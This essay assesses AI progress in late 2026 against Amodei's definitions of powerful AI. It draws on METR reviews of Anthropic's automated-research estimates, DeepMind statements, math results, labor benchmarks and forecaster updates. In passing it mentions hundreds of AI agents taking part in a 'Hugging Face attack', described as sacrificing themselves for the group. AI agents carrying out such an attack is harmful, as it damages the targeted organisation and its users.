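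Outsiders had trouble finding out how close Anthropic was. The company's February risk report drew partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR (2026) found in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey was small, and its questions were too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

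In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the unpublished version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" was defensible, but a reader of the published report would not have guessed how close the estimate was to 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

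METR's own assessment in November used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 on as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

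Lorica notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. They thought AI caused most of the current speed-up but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Their view broadly supports Amodei's statement in September that AI's ability to build AI was the main cause, but it puts the start of the acceleration before the summer. METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways.

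A doubled pace doesn't show that AI can do the research alone, and neither does the amended S-1 that Anthropic filed on 10 November, before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting such an acceleration. Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing therefore gave investors another forecast, about acceleration rather than autonomy.

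Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of its progress that autumn. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (29 November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

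The situation may have changed in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term for any help that AI gives to AI researchers. A lab can have plenty of that help without its capability index rising any faster. The October account deserves more weight because it is backed by numbers. Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement was starting to happen "across the industry". The evidence for this is decent for Anthropic but mixed for its largest rival.

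### Powerful AI, property by property

Amodei's 2024 definition begins with intelligence greater than a Nobel Prize winner's in most relevant fields, and gives proving unsolved theorems as an example. By December 2026 AI had done this many times. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how an internal model found the argument. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and no living mathematician has a comparable record.

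Programming is close behind. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. That is a lower bar than surpassing the very best people, but the gap is narrow in this field.

The evidence in biology and writing is much thinner. Amodei told Chang that models were becoming "surprisingly good" at tasks such as drug design, which he knew from his time as a biologist to be hard. He didn't mention a discovery comparable to CRISPR gene editing. He also said that he didn't let Claude write any of his essays' text, and that it was "not quite there yet" at writing better than he does. Models have improved since he said this in the spring, but writing better than Amodei would not show that they can write as well as a Nobel laureate in literature.

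This pattern matches what he told Patel in February, that he was least sure about tasks whose results nobody can easily check. One result suggests that AI is getting better at such tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments, an ability closer to the scientific judgement that Hassabis considers missing. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. However, these were experiments on AI, which can produce results within hours.

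The definition also requires a model to use a remote worker's tools with more skill than the most capable people. The closest test is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real, previously paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of the next-best models it lists. That is a large rise, but the model still fell short of professionals on almost three projects in five, so on this test it is not more skilled than the most capable people.

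METR's time horizons are the best available evidence of how well AI can work alone. The best public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, without supervision about half the time, provided the tasks have checkable answers. If the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it would reach a 40-hour week in about two months (log₂(40/27) × 3.6), in late January 2027, and four such weeks in a little over nine months, in late August. Amodei's definition includes tasks that take weeks and requires the reliability of a smart employee.

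AI agents can also work in teams. Google DeepMind used a team of agents to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital (2026). Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei described them as "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". Hundreds are still far fewer than millions, and Pagano's role suggests that the best results still benefit from human guidance.

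There is little public evidence about the remaining two properties. The first is that a model can run laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Proving a theorem or doing well on a software benchmark doesn't show whether it can. The second is that a company has enough chips to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of people using today's models at once isn't a good guide to this, because answering a quick question takes much less computing than doing days of research.

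No public AI system in December 2026 therefore meets Amodei's full definition of powerful AI, though several parts of the definition have been met. The labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so it's less certain what exists in private. But Amodei has seen Anthropic's unreleased models, and in the November essay he described AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which suggests he thinks AI is crossing the threshold one field at a time.

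### Most humans at most things

The threshold in the New Delhi speech is easier to reach, and whether AI has reached it depends on what one compares.

Today's best models would outperform a randomly chosen adult at most skilled computer work, not only mathematics and code, because the adult is unlikely to have any training in it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that in simulated emergency cases, where doctors had to ask questions and order tests, a Microsoft system was right 80% of the time and generalist physicians 47%. A system that can beat physicians at this can certainly beat most humans. The Remote Labor Index also supports the claim. Nobody seems to have given its projects to randomly chosen adults, but it would be remarkable if a typical person could match professionals on 41% of projects from trades they had never practised.

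If the threshold compares AI with people at their own jobs, the same 41.3% suggests that AI hasn't reached it, since the professionals did better on most of the projects. McCrory's July finding that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation also suggests this.

A third way to count "things" is by the hours people spend on them. A hospital porter on a busy ward has to decide which patient to move first, which nurse to ask and when to ignore the schedule. People do a great deal of this kind of cognitive work, but nobody can fairly test a model on it unless the model can see the ward and work there. Many office jobs also depend on remembering what a colleague wanted last month or learning a new routine by watching. Most adults do these things well enough without special training, so "most humans" is a much higher standard here than for reading X-rays, and there is no good evidence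 that AI has met it.

If Amodei intended the first comparison, AI has reached the threshold within ten months of his forecast, but the models of February 2026 may already have met it for much written work. He would then have predicted that something already largely true was still some years away. This is another reason to think he had a higher standard in mind.

### Other forecasters moved towards him

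Some well-known independent forecasters brought their dates forward by years while Amodei's moved later by months. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its forecasters all now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

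Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

In February, Amodei's hunch was that there was a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses" by February 2028, or perhaps by February 2029. The AI Futures Project's range for when AI will beat top experts is centred on a 50% chance by the end of 2027. On average, its forecasters are now as optimistic about timing as Amodei was in his shorter estimate, and more optimistic than he was in his longer one. Their threshold is at least as demanding as his in the range of tasks it covers, but it doesn't require millions of copies of the AI.

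They also account for a possible slowdown better than Amodei does. Their forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody deliberately and substantially slows progress, so readers know in advance what would excuse a miss. Amodei made the same assumption on stage in Davos but did not attach it to his June forecast, and by September he was campaigning for such a slowdown.

Forecasters with no shares in Anthropic have converged on dates Amodei was giving in 2024 and 2025, when many people thought them absurd. This counts in his favour, but less than it appears to. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Five days earlier, METR had published such an estimate about Anthropic, using data that Anthropic supplied and largely kept from the public. If Anthropic was that laboratory, Amodei and these forecasters are relying on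 much of the same evidence, and their dates will all be too early if METR has overestimated the acceleration.
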